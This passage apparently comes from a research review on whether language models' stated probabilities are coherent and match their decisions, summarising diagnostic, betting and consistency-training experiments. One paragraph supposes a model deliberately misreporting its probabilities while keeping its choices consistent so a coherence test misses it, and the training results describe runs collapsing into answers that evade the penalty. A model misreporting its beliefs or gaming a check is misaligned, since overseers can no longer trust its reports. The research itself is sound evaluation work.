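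A tester can detect the bell-curve rule by calculating discrimination separately for each question. The rule gives a return below −1 the same probability every day, so its AUROC on that question is 0.5. Pooling all 14 questions would hide this. If the bell curve is right on average, the pooled AUROC is about 0.74, because the rule gives wide ranges higher probabilities than narrow ones and returns fall in wide ranges more often.

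### Stated probabilities and choices

A model's stated probabilities can be coherent without being the ones that guide its choices. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease and a 0.7 probability of not having it, then recommends treatment for 100 of them. Of those 100, 40 have the disease, compared with 20 of the other 100. The stated probabilities are coherent, and they are also calibrated, because 60 of the 200 patients are ill. Yet the patients the model chose to treat are twice as likely to be ill as the rest, even though it stated the same probability for everyone.

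*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient's illness. If it does, learning the model's decision should not improve a prediction of the diagnosis. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts, so that neither answer could influence the other. In the example, learning the decision reduces the mean squared error of such a prediction from 0.21 to 0.20, or about 5 percent.

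The study covered four diagnostic tasks and four model settings, and the decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, though some of the smaller reductions could be due to chance. The study also checked whether higher stated probabilities moved the models towards actions that make more sense if the disease is present. Only one combination, Llama on fever cases, clearly failed.

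The information test needs outcome labels, but the check on the direction of choices does not. Neither requires researchers to know how the model values different outcomes. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on a separate test of probabilistic coherence, so neither kind of test is a good substitute for the other.

Newer models' judgements and decisions seem to match their stated probabilities more closely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions in each of 1,500 cases, 500 each on kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. They then tried to predict each model's answers from a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance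 of all the other answers used together.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision as a probability threshold of one third, as a choice in which a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, and as a bet at odds of 2 to 1. The three versions are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected payoff. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet. This need not be irrational, since a dislike of risk could also explain it. Such framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

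Small models still have trouble even with simple decisions. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters on choices with stated costs. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of acting unnecessarily and $c_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act when needed, a model should act when its probability is at least

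$$p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent the student from dropping out costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if it puts the probability of dropping out above about 0.09. Withholding support is therefore inconsistent with a stated probability of 0.3. The small models often made such mistakes. Their probabilities also changed when the researchers introduced the costs, although the evidence about the student stayed the same.

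Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action these implied. The models became much more consistent, including on subjects left out of training. But the training did not correct the probabilities, so a model that wrongly gave a student a 0.02 chance of dropping out would learn to withhold support more reliably.

A tester can also look for inconsistent choices without asking for probabilities. Andrews describes a test by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito for whether any single set of probabilities could explain someone's investments. A model would fail this test if it bought more tickets for rain than for no rain when the prices were equal, but more tickets for no rain when rain tickets cost half as much as the others.

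If each extra unit of money is worth no more to the model than the last, the first choice makes sense only if rain has a probability of at least 0.5, and the second only if that probability is at most 1/3. No probability satisfies both conditions. The same reasoning can show that a model's choices don't follow its stated probability, as when it gives rain a probability of 0.3 but buys more rain tickets than no-rain tickets at equal prices.

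A coherence test can miss deliberate misreporting. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could state false probabilities and make choices that match them. Outcome labels might show that the stated probabilities are wrong, but not whether the model had more accurate ones that it did not report.

### Training for coherence

These blind spots matter more when developers train a model to be coherent, because the training can produce answers that pass the test and are useless otherwise. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose consistency between answers as a general training goal. One version of their objective is

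$$\max_\theta\;\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E[\phi],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal L$ for an ordinary training objective and $\lambda$ for the weight placed on consistency. The score $\phi$ is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones. A model that never commits itself to anything can get the best possible $\phi$, so Pres and colleagues warn against training for consistency alone. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. Andrews, who proposes the arbitrage profit as a training penalty, likewise wants it to supplement other training signals, because a coherent model can still have terrible probabilities and goals.

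Earlier experiments had been encouraging. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small models on an artificial language that could only state the order of 200 objects. The texts came from 15 simulated authors, who were each consistent but partly disagreed with the others. The models' probabilities were incoherent at first but became more coherent when the models wrote new texts from their strongest beliefs and trained on them.

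An earlier study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, attributes the initial inconsistency to models counting the authors' votes on each sentence separately. For example, three authors might put three objects in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three say that A comes before B, two that B comes before C, and two that C comes before A. A model that gives each of these claims a probability of ⅔ is coherent, because it can give each author's order a probability of ⅓. But if it asserts every claim with a probability above ½, it asserts an impossible cycle. A coherence test would miss this contradiction because it checks the probabilities and not the assertions.

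Betz and Richardson found that the models' answers became more informative as they became more consistent, so the models were not resolving contradictions by giving up beliefs. But more informative answers are not necessarily more accurate. Where the original texts disagreed, there was no correct order for the models to learn. Betz and Richardson also mixed four sentences from those texts with every ten the models had written, which may have kept the models from drifting too far.

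Dragonevskiy found that the outcome can be much worse. In experiment E-A1, the control runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on facts with known answers. The other runs added a penalty equal to a bettor's best profit on two kinds of sets of bets: those on a claim and its negation in the same format, and those on the same claim in two formats. A second experiment, E-A1b, also added a calibration term.

| | Before training | Facts only (4 runs) | Facts and penalty (4 runs) | Facts, penalty and calibration term (10 runs) |
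|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.862 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.704 | 0.914 |

The penalty cut the profit on negations by about a factor of 100, even on claims outside the training data. But two of its four runs collapsed, and their answers about chains of comparisons were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy observed two forms of collapse. In one, every probability was 0.5. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer depended on whether the claims were true.

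Both forms avoid the penalty completely. A wider panel would have exposed the first, because answering 0.5 to everything is incoherent on the share panel. Exposing the second reliably requires outcome labels, because the answers could all come from one false picture of the world and so be coherent on any panel.

The calibration term in E-A1b was the squared difference between a claim's probability and its truth value, 1 or 0. Dragonevskiy applied it to the claims in the bettor's books whose truth was known, so training now needed labels for the same claims it was meant to make more coherent. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse. One of the other two clearly deteriorated, and the other missed the required accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy on new facts was slightly above the 0.832 of the experiment's own control runs.

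The calibration term probably explains much of the improvement, but it was not the only change. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the penalty from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best saved version from each run, chosen partly for accuracy. The lower weight seems not to have been decisive, because four runs with the calibration term and the original weight also did well. Keeping the best version could have hidden some collapses, and no experiment combined the penalty with this selection but left out the calibration term.

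E-A3 tested the calibration term without the penalty. The median profit on negations was 0.118, compared with 0.282 in the control runs and 0.0015 with both the term and the penalty. The profit between formats did not improve without the penalty. Calibration training therefore made claims and their negations more consistent, but it did not make the model give the same answer in both formats.

The method was less stable in a larger model. In E-A2, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-7B with the penalty and the calibration term, and the profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0.000. But one of the four runs collapsed, with an accuracy of 0.513 on new facts. Four later runs, with either a weaker penalty or a stronger calibration term, did not collapse. These runs are too few to show more than that the collapse can be avoided at this size.

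E-A3 also re-examined the models from Dragonevskiy's first measurements, before any of this training. The 7-billion-parameter model had seemed almost perfectly coherent, with a median arbitrage profit of 0.0001. Dragonevskiy now measured how far its probabilities were from 0.5, using

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The confidence score is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9 and 1 for certainty. The model scored close to 1 on almost every type of claim, so it was almost fully confident as well as almost perfectly coherent. As in Matta and colleagues' study, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 probably helped the model pass the coherence test.

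Some of the claims were about invented subjects. A model has no basis for confidence in these claims, so they can reveal overconfidence without outcome labels. SmolLM3-3B, from a different model family, scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real subjects than on invented ones, as expected if its confidence depends on the information it has about a subject.
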